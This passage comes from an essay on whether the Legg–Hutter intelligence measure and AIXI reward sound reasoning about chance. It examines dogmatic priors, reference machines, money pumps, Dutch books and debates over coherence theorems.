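Suppose another player thinks that 0, 1 and 2 heads are equally likely because there are three possible results, a mistake similar to one that the mathematician d'Alembert made. This player sees no reason to prefer any guess, so picks one at random. The chance of being right is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, so the player earns about 33 cents a round. But a player with the same false belief who says "1" every time out of habit earns 50 cents. V(π, μ) depends only on the guesses, so this player gets the same score as one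 who understands the game.

The belief can be coherent. If a player has no idea how the coins are biased, and spreads credence evenly over every bias that the two might share, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/3 each on the first toss. A coherent player then learns from the results, and after 50 rounds in which half the coins landed heads, this player's credence in exactly one head is 49.5%. It is a mistake to keep saying 1/3 after that, or to derive 1/3 from the assumption that the coins are fair.

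Habit keeps the mistaken player on the best guess, "1", only while the guesses seem equally good. Suppose a correct guess of "2" pays $1.10 and the others still pay $1. The player now expects about 37 cents from guessing "2" and 33 cents from guessing "1", so they switch to "2" and earn an average of 27.5 cents a round instead of 50.

To calculate how the original mistake affects the overall score, we need rewards that never add up to more than 1, which we can get by halving the prize each round, starting from 1/2. The sound player's value in the game is then 1/2 and the random guesser's is 1/3, a difference of 1/6. If the game's shortest program has 20 bits, the mistake lowers the random guesser's score by 1/6 × 2^(−20), or about 0.00000016. But if the guesser loses the same 1/6 in each of a hundred environments with 10-bit programs, its score falls by 100 × 1/6 × 2^(−10), or about 0.016.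 That is roughly a hundred thousand times as much, and a serious loss on a scale that stops at 1. Under this measure, an error about chance therefore matters little unless it recurs across many simple environments that involve chance.

An agent can also do well at the Two Coins Game without any view about coins. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that records how much reward has followed each action. It takes the most rewarding action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would soon settle on "1" and earn about 48 cents a round. Legg and Hutter argue that this learner has a higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

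### The thirteenth banknote

Legg and Hutter use a game to discuss whether a score that counts only rewards favours the lucky over the sensible. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" If you say yes, you get the note, and if you say no, the questioner keeps it. After twelve rounds you have worked this out, so you say yes to the thirteenth note, and the questioner shoots you. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might have said no in that round and survived by "dumb luck". Legg and Hutter think saying yes was still the intelligent choice, and that a good test must reward such choices on average, even if they sometimes end badly.

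The formula mostly supports their view. The dim player does score higher in the game with the gun. If each note is worth 1/20 of the available reward, the sensible player collects 12 notes and dies, while the dim player misses only the thirteenth and collects 19, an advantage of 7/20. But the formula also includes the ordinary game, in which the thirteenth note is like all the others and saying no loses 1/20. For saying no to be better overall, the gun game would need more than a seventh of the ordinary game's weight. Three extra bits of program bring its weight down to an eighth, and "but shoot on the thirteenth yes" should take more than three bits on any ordinary machine. If it takes ten, the sensible player's gain in the ordinary game outweighs the loss in the gun game by about 146 to 1.

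This calculation treats death as the loss of seven notes. A player with a long and rewarding life ahead would lose far more by being shot, so even a small weight on the gun game could be a reason to say *no*. But there is another game, with a program about as short, in which the questioner shoots anyone who says *no* to the thirteenth note, and the first twelve rounds give no evidence about which of these games the player is in. The two dangers roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary reason for taking the money.

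So the formula rewards the sensible choice on average, as Legg and Hutter wanted, but not the reasoning behind it. A player who always says yes, without noticing any pattern, scores as well in these games as one who worked out the rule.

### A table of AIXI's moves

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can do almost as well as AIXI without reasoning. Their version of the measure discounts rewards, so later ones count for less. Their Theorem 11 implies that for any margin ε > 0, some computable agent scores within ε of the maximum.

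The proof uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise in the first k steps, where k is large enough that everything after step k makes up less than a fraction ε of the total discounted reward. The agent follows the table for k steps and then repeats one action forever. It matches AIXI exactly for the first k steps, so it can lose only the reward that comes later, which is less than a fraction ε of the total.

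For example, if each step counts for 95% as much as the one before, the steps after the 90th carry 0.95^90, or just under 1%, of the total. A table for 90 steps therefore comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score. If the environment can send only two signals at each step, the table needs about 10^27 entries. With a hundred possible signals it needs about 10^178, far more than the 10^90 bits that one physicist's estimate allows for the whole universe. The theorem proves only that such a table exists. No one could fill it in, because no computer can calculate AIXI's actions in general.

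For the first k steps, the table acts as if it had AIXI's credences, so its behaviour can fairly be described as coherent. After step k, though, the table's owner can replace the repeated action with any computable behaviour, and the agent will still score within ε of the maximum. In environments that reward accurate forecasts, it could spend the rest of time announcing that "A and B" is more probable than A, which would make it incoherent by any behavioural test.

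The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary lookup table to argue that a machine could hold a convincing conversation without being intelligent. Before Leike and Hutter proved their theorem, Legg and Hutter replied to Block that if a machine performs well in a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. On that view, the table is nearly as intelligent as anything could be. Finding this absurd is a reason to reject the measure as an account of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the measure requires sound reasoning about chance.

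### A coherent agent that loses to random guessing

Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent can reason coherently and still do very badly. Their example is AIXI with a bad universal prior, which they call the *dogmatic prior*.

To construct it, take any computable way of behaving, π, to serve as the dogma. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, the average of all computable environments under a universal prior. Then define a new environment, ν. As long as the agent does what π says, ν produces the same observations and rewards, with the same probabilities, as ξ. If the agent ever departs from π, the reward is 0 from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The agent's new prior combines the two:

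ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio matters. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident in ν and 1% confident in ξ. Because ξ gives every computable environment some weight and the new prior ξ′ keeps a small share of it, ξ′ is still universal and the agent hasn't ruled out any of these environments.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. After a million observations, the agent is exactly as confident that disobedience leads to hell as it was at the start. One act of disobedience followed by a reward would refute ν. But the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from disobeying, which is less than 0.01 here. If it expects more than 0.01 from obeying, it obeys and never gets this evidence.

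Leike and Hutter apply this to a game in which the agent gets a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. Suppose the dogma is a way of guessing that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Following it earns a third of the available reward. Random guessing would earn half, but a third is still well above 0.01, so AIXI follows the dogma.

The agent may give wrong answers even when it knows what is coming. If the sequence is an endless string of 1s and the dogma is to say "1, 0, 0" over and over, the agent soon becomes practically certain that the next bit is a 1. It still says "0" when the dogma requires it, because it thinks it would lose all future reward by answering correctly. Its predictions about the results of its own behaviour, including the reward it earns, converge to the truth, so it is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

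This agent commits none of the standard errors. Its credences obey the probability axioms, it updates by Bayes' rule, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. In a result they call "Some AIXIs are stupid", Leike and Hutter show that a suitable dogma can bring its score, measured with the original ξ, as close as one likes to the lowest that any agent can get. So probabilistic coherence is not sufficient for a high Legg–Hutter score. It is not necessary either, because the lookup table can come close to the maximum without it.

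The second half of that conclusion depends on the weights used in the measure. If the measure used ξ′ instead of ξ, the dogmatic agent would have the highest possible score, because AIXI always scores highest under its own prior. But that score would not show that the agent is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which depends on the results an agent actually gets rather than those it expects.

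In the prediction game, the dogma can't trap an AIXI agent that cares only about the next reward. Hell in the future is no threat to it, so it predicts the sequence successfully. The trap works only on agents that plan ahead, and planning ahead is usually a mark of intelligence.

### Choosing the reference machine

In the banknote game, the danger of saying yes and the danger of saying no cancelled because the programs describing them were about equally long. A dogmatic prior corresponds to a reference machine on which programs that punish disobedience are short and programs that punish obedience are long. Legg and Hutter recognised in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, and they suggested limiting the machine's complexity. They expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

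Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that an unrestricted choice of machine can badly distort the measure. For any environment, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires every other program to start with a long string of zeros. That environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have almost none.

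If the chosen environment is the Two Coins Game with halving prizes, the sound player scores about 1/4 and the random guesser about 1/6, and their performance in other environments makes no noticeable difference. An equally valid machine could favour an environment that rewards only bets on tails after a run of heads, and there an agent with the gambler's fallacy would score very highly. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score within ε of the maximum.

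The usual reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so program lengths differ by at most a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if program lengths on two machines never differ by more than c bits, the prior weights for the same environment can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. The guarantees keep the same form, but a difference of only 10 bits allows a factor of about a million. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), however, argues that the specific choice of machine matters little if everyone agrees on a minimal one as a common standard.

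That is more reassuring for prediction than for action. An agent that only predicts a sequence sees the next item whatever it predicted, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes. If the agent also acts, it may never see the evidence that would have corrected its prior, and Leike and Hutter show that no general result of the same kind can hold for AIXI.

It also isn't clear that agreeing to use machines with short interpreters for one another would exclude dogmatic ones. With ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with only 7 extra bits. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the interpreter has to include a description of the dogma, but "do nothing" doesn't take long to describe. Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of a natural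 machine, and averaging over machines doesn't remove the need for one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes putting a prior on the machines themselves, and proves that this leads back to the same class of priors if every universal machine is included.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) took the practical step of choosing a machine. They built a test that runs agents in randomly generated programs written in BF, a language with only eight symbols. BF can't produce random events, so they added an instruction that does. Without it, the test would have had no coin flips, although an agent would still have had to cope with not knowing which program it faced. How heavily the measure penalises mistakes about chance therefore depends partly on how easily the machine can produce random events.

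Legg and Veness also let the first bit of each program decide whether to reverse the rewards, so every game has an equally likely counterpart in which success is punished. Random behaviour therefore scores zero on average, which is a natural baseline. The reversal also changes the result for the coin guessers. Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes an earlier theorem that, on machines with this kind of symmetry, any agent that would behave the same way if all its rewards changed sign scores exactly 0.

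The player who always says "1" and the random guesser are both such agents. The first loses in the reversed game what it gains in the ordinary one, so the two now tie. The simple learner that records its rewards does better than both. It settles on "1" in the ordinary game and avoids it in the reversed one, so it comes out ahead by about 22 cents per pair of rounds. The symmetric measure still scores results rather than beliefs, but it gives no credit for a correct habit that doesn't respond to results, which seems closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

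Even a symmetric measure can miss large differences in competence. Alexander and Pedersen imagine a Garden of Eden in which an agent keeps a reward of 1 unless it takes a forbidden action. One agent takes it with a probability of 1% on each turn, and another with a probability of 99%. After a hundred turns, the first still has a 37% chance of having kept its reward, while the second's chance is 1 in 10^200. But over infinitely many turns, both are certain to take the action eventually, so their expected reward is 0. Alexander and Pedersen construct a machine on which all the other environments cancel out, so the two agents get the same overall score. They propose measuring intelligence with *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that the more careful agent can score slightly higher.

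### Luck and simplicity

Hibbard's other objections would apply even if everyone agreed on a machine. The formula gives more weight to simple environments, and discounting does the same for early steps, so a lucky first move in a simple environment can add more to the score than great skill in a complex one. Suppose half the reward in an environment with a 10-bit program depends on the first action, before the agent can have learned anything. Getting that action right adds 2^(−11) to the score. Mastering an environment with a 30-bit program adds at most 2^(−30), so the lucky move is worth as much as mastering about 500,000 such environments.

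This luck differs from the dim player's in the banknote game and is harder to excuse. With the symmetric measure, one can reply that an untaught first move that wins in one game loses in its twin. But Hibbard's point about difficulty remains. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, such as the rule behind a sequence, whereas the formula uses programs as the questions an agent must solve. Longer programs are often harder questions, so it is odd that they should count for less. Legg and Hutter answer that an agent that expects simple worlds should do well on average, which requires simple worlds to carry more weight. Hibbard accepts that the weights must shrink eventually, since there are infinitely many environments and the total is finite.

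Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They consider "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They say that defences of Occam's razor in machine learning tend to be practical, based on computation and predicting new data, and don't assume that the world is simple. They also object to having to choose one hypothesis at all, since a scientist could report what follows from each hypothesis that fits the evidence.

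The criticism is strong as a point about justification but less damaging to the mathematics. AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits and gives the simpler ones more weight, rather than picking only the simplest. Some assumption about which environments matter is also unavoidable. Hibbard considers a finite set of environments that never return to the same state and gives those of equal size equal weight. He proves that every agent then gets the same score. The past gives no information about the future in such a collection, so the sound player and the mistaken one do equally well on average. A measure of intelligence therefore has to favour environments with patterns, though this doesn't show that program length is the right way to favour them.

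In their alternative, Dominitz and Manski first discard any action that is *dominated*, meaning that another action does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Almost everyone accepts this step. Dominitz and Manski hold that no single way of choosing among the remaining actions is best.

For agents facing all computable environments, discarding dominated behaviours rules out nothing. Leike and Hutter prove that no behaviour is dominated, because for any behaviour there is a computable environment that rewards it forever and punishes a given rival. Always guessing "0 heads" is clearly worse than always guessing "1" if the coins are fair, but some computable environment rewards it. The theory therefore provides no basis for calling a basic error about chance a mistake unless the environments are weighted, and then the answer depends on a choice of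 weights that nobody has fully justified.

Dominitz and Manski write mainly about missing data, which leaves questions that more data of the same kind can't settle, such as how patients who received one treatment would have responded to another. The dogmatic agent has much the same problem, because it has unlimited data about obedience and none about disobedience. Its fault is the assumption it uses to fill the gap, which neither coherence nor experience will correct.

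Adding up performance in different environments is also a choice. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that the formula assumes these performances can be compared and combined into one number, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt. Genewein and colleagues concede part of this, saying critics may reasonably object that an average over all computable worlds isn't the relevant measure for systems that have to work in ours, and that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

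### Repairs

The dogmatic agent explores too little. Leike and Hutter discuss one fix, Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which sometimes acts just to learn. With any reference machine, BayesExp's average performance approaches the best possible from the situations it gets itself into. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where its actions hardly matter. BayesExp also has to take some actions that it knows will probably lose it a lot of reward or be dangerous.

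*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a similar result for *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. With ε = 0.01, a dogmatic agent would pick something other than ν about once in a hundred draws. It would eventually draw an environment in which disobedience is rewarded, try disobeying, and discover that nothing terrible happens. Its performance then approaches the best possible. If it can also recover from its mistakes, it loses less and less reward per step, on average, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, and this loss shrinks towards zero.

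Thompson sampling keeps the agent's credences coherent and changes only how it acts on them. Some of those actions are worse than the alternatives by the agent's own estimate. A long-run guarantee also doesn't ensure a high Legg–Hutter score, because the discounted version of the measure gives most of its weight to the early steps, when the agent may still be losing reward by experimenting.

Other recent work extends AIXI but doesn't try to solve this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. AIXI can't do this because it considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself. The new agents can form consistent predictions of one another, but their prior still depends on a reference machine chosen by convention.

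*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses the fear of hell to make an agent safer. The agent has a broad prior, so it can never rule out that something it hasn't yet seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on. This makes it cautious in new situations, where the risk of a harmful mistake is greatest. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally hands control to a mentor and learns from what follows. The expected number of these exploratory steps in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T, so their share of the agent's time shrinks. If a mentor disobeyed the dogma and came to no harm, a dogmatic agent would get evidence it would never collect on its own.

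## Circular taxi rides and bets that lose for certain: whether optimisation removes incoherence

An agent can do very well on a score that counts only rewards and still reason badly about chance. But such an agent may be unlikely to exist if whatever makes agents capable also removes their inconsistencies. The best-known argument that it does begins with examples in which an inconsistent agent spends money and gets nothing in return.

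### Three taxi rides

Yudkowsky gives an example of circular preferences in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred city. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller takes three rides, spends $150 and ends up back in Berkeley, where nothing prevents the traveller from repeating the circuit. The idea comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 talk, he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

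Philosophers call an agent like this a *money pump*. The trip is a mistake whichever city is best, as long as the traveller consistently wants money, because staying in Berkeley would leave them in the same place with $150 more.

However, the fault is in the traveller's preferences, not in their judgement of probability. Every taxi goes where the traveller expects, at the price they expect.

People can lose money in a similar way even when they know every probability exactly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simplified version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a value of 0, the first choice implies that $1 million is worth more than 90% of what $5 million is worth, and the second implies that it is worth less.

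To exploit this, a bookmaker sets a switch to the 10% chance of $1 million and rolls two ten-sided dice to decide the result. The player can win only if the first die shows a 9. Before the roll, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die shows a 9, the choice becomes one between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Whatever the dice show, the player ends up a penny or two poorer than if they had left the switch alone.

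### Two tickets on a minister

Inconsistent credences can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Take the forecaster who gives a minister a 20% chance of resigning this year (A), but a 30% chance of resigning this year over a scandal (A and B). Suppose the forecaster treats these figures as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. The forecaster buys an "A and B" ticket from a bookmaker for 30 cents and sells the bookmaker an A ticket for 20 cents. The forecaster is now 10 cents down, and three things can happen.

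| Outcome | Forecaster collects on "A and B" | Forecaster pays out on A | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns over a scandal | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Resigns for another reason | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| Stays in office | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money in every outcome. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the minister.

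The conjunction fallacy can even cause a certain loss in a single exchange. Suppose the forecaster owns a ticket on A and values the "A and B" ticket 10 cents higher. Paying 5 cents to swap the first for the second then seems worthwhile. But the new ticket pays only when the old one would have, so the forecaster is always at least 5 cents worse off than if they had kept the old ticket.

### What the theorem assumes

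According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if an agent's betting prices break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a net loss to one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms. Hájek's survey, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, uses an analogy to explain why the converse matters: anyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to follow the rule, because those who follow it die too.

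The theorem is about prices, so applying it to credences requires further assumptions. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out two of them. The first is that an agent with credence *p* in a claim ought to pay *p* × S for a bet that pays S if the claim is true. The second is that an agent that ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. Philosophers call this second assumption the *package principle*.

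Both assumptions have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. This person might accept either of two $2 bets, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. Schwarz adds that an incoherent agent that cares about the net result of all its transactions has no obvious reason to make every one of them. If the forecaster sees both tickets at once, they can add up the figures in the table and refuse.

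The swap doesn't rely on the package principle, since it is one choice between two tickets. In an even simpler case, there is no bookmaker, and someone offers the forecaster one of the tickets as a present. If the forecaster chooses the one that seems more likely to pay, they choose "A and B", although the ticket on A pays whenever that one does and sometimes when it doesn't. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed using choices of this kind to find out which of two events an agent considers more probable, and *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) builds on the method. The conjunction fallacy is therefore unusually easy to turn into a bad choice, provided the agent acts on it.

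Most incoherent agents lose nothing unless somebody offers them the right bets. Hájek points out that an agent can turn the bets down, and that the mere possibility of a cunning bookmaker is little reason to worry, just as the possibility of a painful death in Venice is little reason to avoid the city. The bookmaker could also take the wrong side of the bets. If the forecaster *sells* "A and B" for 30 cents and *buys* A for 20, they gain at least 10 cents for certain. Hájek calls this a Czech book. It is a weak argument for incoherence, because a coherent agent can have sure gains too, for example by paying 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 whether or not the minister resigns.

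The danger is greatest for an agent that must quote prices and let an opponent choose which side of each bet to take. A firm that must quote prices to anyone who asks is close to this position, but an agent that makes private forecasts is very far from it.

Philosophers who defend the argument often reply that the bets only illustrate a conflict in the agent's evaluations, which exists even if there is no bookmaker. On this reading, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, the agent values the same thing differently depending on how someone describes it. This is a reasonable defence of coherence as a standard of rationality, though philosophers still dispute it. But it doesn't help to show that capable agents will *become* coherent, because a process that improves an agent by correcting its losses needs losses that actually happen, or at least ones that somebody foresees.

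### From losses to coherence

Yudkowsky's argument about powerful agents runs as follows.

1. Incoherence corresponds to behaviour that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards, like the circular taxi ride.
2. Strong and general optimisation tends to eliminate such behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. If an incoherence is simple enough for people to predict in advance, the agent could also find it in advance and remove it. If it is large enough for people to care about, it will usually do enough damage to be worth removing.
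4. So people should not expect to be able to predict any particular large incoherence in a highly optimised agent.

Optimisation here includes any process that favours better results, such as natural selection, training by reward, programmers fixing faults, or an agent rewriting its own code. None of these requires knowing the theorems. For example, a programmer who finds $150 of pointless taxi fares in an agent's accounts will want to stop them, even without having heard of money pumps.

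Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how coherent the agent looks to people, so it is related to the idea of efficiency. He doesn't claim that the agent is perfectly coherent, because that would take more computation than any real agent has. The agent might, for instance, rate a theorem as less likely than the theorem together with a lemma that suggests a proof.

Omohundro argues that an AI could find its own mistakes without a bookmaker to exploit them. Markets and evolution also push agents towards rationality, because competitors benefit from finding one another's mistakes, but they correct only the mistakes that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that examines its own design can look for every weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro says it will have a reason to remove them all, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. An AI that did this would probably catch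 its own belief in the gambler's fallacy, since a quick simulation would refute it.

Without this sort of self-examination, much depends on what the optimisation process measures. Consider the coin machine, whose bets on tails usually cost it most of its wealth but leave its *average* wealth unchanged. If a developer trained many copies and rewarded average winnings, the training would put no pressure on the machine's belief. It would if the developer rewarded the logarithm of wealth, or kept only the copies that hadn't lost money. Whether the loss is certain, the distinguishing feature of a Dutch book, doesn't matter in either case. A bet that loses on average and comes up often can put far more pressure on an agent than a certain loss of ten cents that almost never comes up.

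### Yudkowsky's own exceptions

The Arbital article lists several ways the argument could fail. The most relevant to elementary mistakes about chance is that some predictable incoherences might do no damage, so removing them may not be worth even a little computing power. A machine that believes tails is due but never bets on coins would be an example. Yudkowsky adds that nobody could exploit such an error to leave the agent worse off, including by making it spend resources it would otherwise keep. The exception would therefore no longer cover the machine once someone started selling it overpriced bets on tails.

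A particular kind of incoherence might also survive because the process that makes an agent capable does not correct it. The agent must also fail to notice it, or it will correct itself later. One example might be a training process that rewarded answers to scientific questions but never scored a probability, although an agent that is bad at probability would get some of those answers wrong.

A system could also be powerful without having been through much optimisation. Someone might take a fixed set of known algorithms, run them on an enormous amount of hardware, and stop the system from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky thinks this could produce a visibly incoherent system. Elsewhere he gives a 75% chance that an agent powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence will have faced strong, general optimisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has criticised the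 argument, found the distinction hard to follow because known algorithms, such as the standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, are often highly optimised already.

Finally, there might be something better than probability theory. Humans haven't been thinking about these questions for long, and an advanced agent might use a method that looks incoherent to us because we don't understand it. Yudkowsky considers this possible but notes that it wouldn't let us predict any *particular* incoherence, unless we knew the method and it led to the equivalent of circular taxi rides. It is also hard to see how such a method could justify the conjunction fallacy, because choosing a ticket that pays if A and B both happen over one that pays the same prize if A happens does worse whenever A happens without B.

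### Whether any behaviour is incoherent

Shah's main objection is that the argument rules out no behaviour. An agent *maximises expected utility* if it gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains Shah's point with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. If whatever the creature actually does in each situation has a utility of 1, and everything else has a utility of 0, the creature maximises expected utility. Similarly, the taxi passenger may enjoy a round trip. Grace notes that people often pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home without being money-pumped.

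Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined the objection in detail and largely agreed with it. If an agent can have preferences about entire histories of the world, its behaviour will always satisfy some such preference. We could insist that the agent care only about the state of the world at each moment, but this would exclude sensible goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years, because no single moment contains enough information to tell whether the author succeeded. Strictly speaking, the restriction wouldn't show that the traveller is incoherent either, because the traveller who returns to Berkeley is older and has new memories, and so is never in exactly the same state as before.

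One way to give the idea some content is to fix in advance what counts as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this for a simple world in which the present state and the agent's action determine what happens next, and the agent's values concern the state at some final time. If that state consists only of the traveller's location and bank balance, enjoying taxi rides cannot justify the circular trip, which would make sense only if the traveller wanted to be poorer.

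Shah's objection is about preferences, but it extends to probabilities if behaviour is the only evidence. Ngo notes that for any limited record of an agent's actions on incomplete information, some peculiar prior will justify them. An agent that bets on tails after three heads may believe that coins have a growing tendency to switch. Someone who picks the "A and B" ticket may just like tickets about scandals.

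The excuse fails if the agent also reports its credences or if we can find them inside it. Credences of 0.3 in "A and B" and 0.2 in A are incoherent under any utility function, because the rule they break doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Similarly, the coin machine reports that the flips are independent, which rules out the peculiar prior. We might be wrong about what the agent believes, but that is a measurement problem.

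Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, suggested a way to repair Yudkowsky's argument so that it handles the twitching creature. He would group together all histories of the world that no optimisation process is likely to treat differently, and let utility depend only on the group. Nobody selects for one exact sequence of twitches over another, so both sequences go in the same group, and we can no longer describe the creature as pursuing its favourite. The $150 still affects utility, because many processes do select for money.

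Shah replies that this sort of repair relies on facts about which goals people and other processes actually have, and that once we know those facts, coherence theorems add little. This seems right about the theorems, but it is a weaker objection to the prediction that optimisation will remove elementary errors about chance, because that prediction always depended on what developers and competitors care about. They generally care about accurate forecasts and winning bets, and rarely about whether an agent likes particular tickets for their own sake. Some optimisers do have the opposite interest, such as the taxi company, which profits as long as the traveller's preferences stay circular.

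### Whether the theorems exist

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. Yudkowsky's article says a family of theorems shows that agents without coherent probabilities and a consistent utility function will behave in self-destructive ways. Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found that none states that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative.

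The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns choices between lotteries with known chances. It proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circles like the traveller's, and the other two, *independence* and *continuity*, govern how preferences behave when lotteries are mixed. The theorem does not prove that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose money, so that claim needs a separate argument for each axiom.

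Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend this way. Neth gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a doctor and as a rock star, who thinks neither is better but also doesn't think they are equally good. A slightly higher salary for the doctor wouldn't make this person prefer medicine. Offered the better-paid medical job, they might swap it for the music career, and then swap that for the same medical job at the lower salary. They can avoid this loss by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse. An agent with incomplete preferences and a good memory can therefore escape exploitation without maximising expected utility.

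None of this excuses a mistake about chance. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities as given, and the person choosing a career may have excellent forecasts of how each would turn out. Neth proves that we can assign precise credences to agents whose preferences are incomplete, or who make the choices in the Allais paradox, or who sometimes take a lottery that is plainly worse than another. Many people do the last of these even when they know the odds. In a 1998 experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete, most subjects preferred the second of these lotteries:

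- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96;
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

For any given amount, the first lottery is at least as likely as the second to pay that much or more. The subjects didn't have to estimate any probabilities, so their mistake must have been in how they compared the lotteries.

Beliefs can be incomplete in much the same way as preferences. An agent that can't settle on one credence for A might buy the $1 ticket on A for at most 15 cents and sell it for no less than 35. The usual Dutch book theorem doesn't cover this agent, because it assumes that the highest buying price equals the lowest selling price. If the gaps between the agent's buying and selling prices are wide enough, nobody can make a Dutch book against it, so avoiding certain losses doesn't require precise credences. But an agent that will buy the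 ticket on "A and B" for 30 cents and sell the ticket on A for 20 can still be made to lose at least 10 cents, however far apart its other buying and selling prices are.

Some criticism does apply equally to beliefs and preferences. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects any argument that condemns a credence or a preference because of the losing choices it would lead to. One problem with such arguments is that a certain loss isn't always the worst option. Hájek observes that losing a penny for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. This counts against using the bets to prove that incoherence is *irrational*. Yudkowsky's prediction doesn't need that proof, since a developer may correct a loss without deciding what kind of fault it reveals.

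### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace defends a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, that incoherence creates an incentive to change. Coherence can matter by making some behaviour less likely, even if it makes none impossible. Grace identifies three ways this could happen: the agent may reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may favour a coherent version, or coherent rivals may outcompete it.

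Grace also answers Shah by distinguishing what an agent does from what goes on inside it. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is more likely to move because that couple has a conflict to resolve.

Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership without the morning classes that were the reason for the upgrade. An outsider could invent a goal that this sequence serves. But if the program's actual goal is for its user to have money and a good membership, and it weighs these inconsistently from one offer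 to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to remove the inconsistency.

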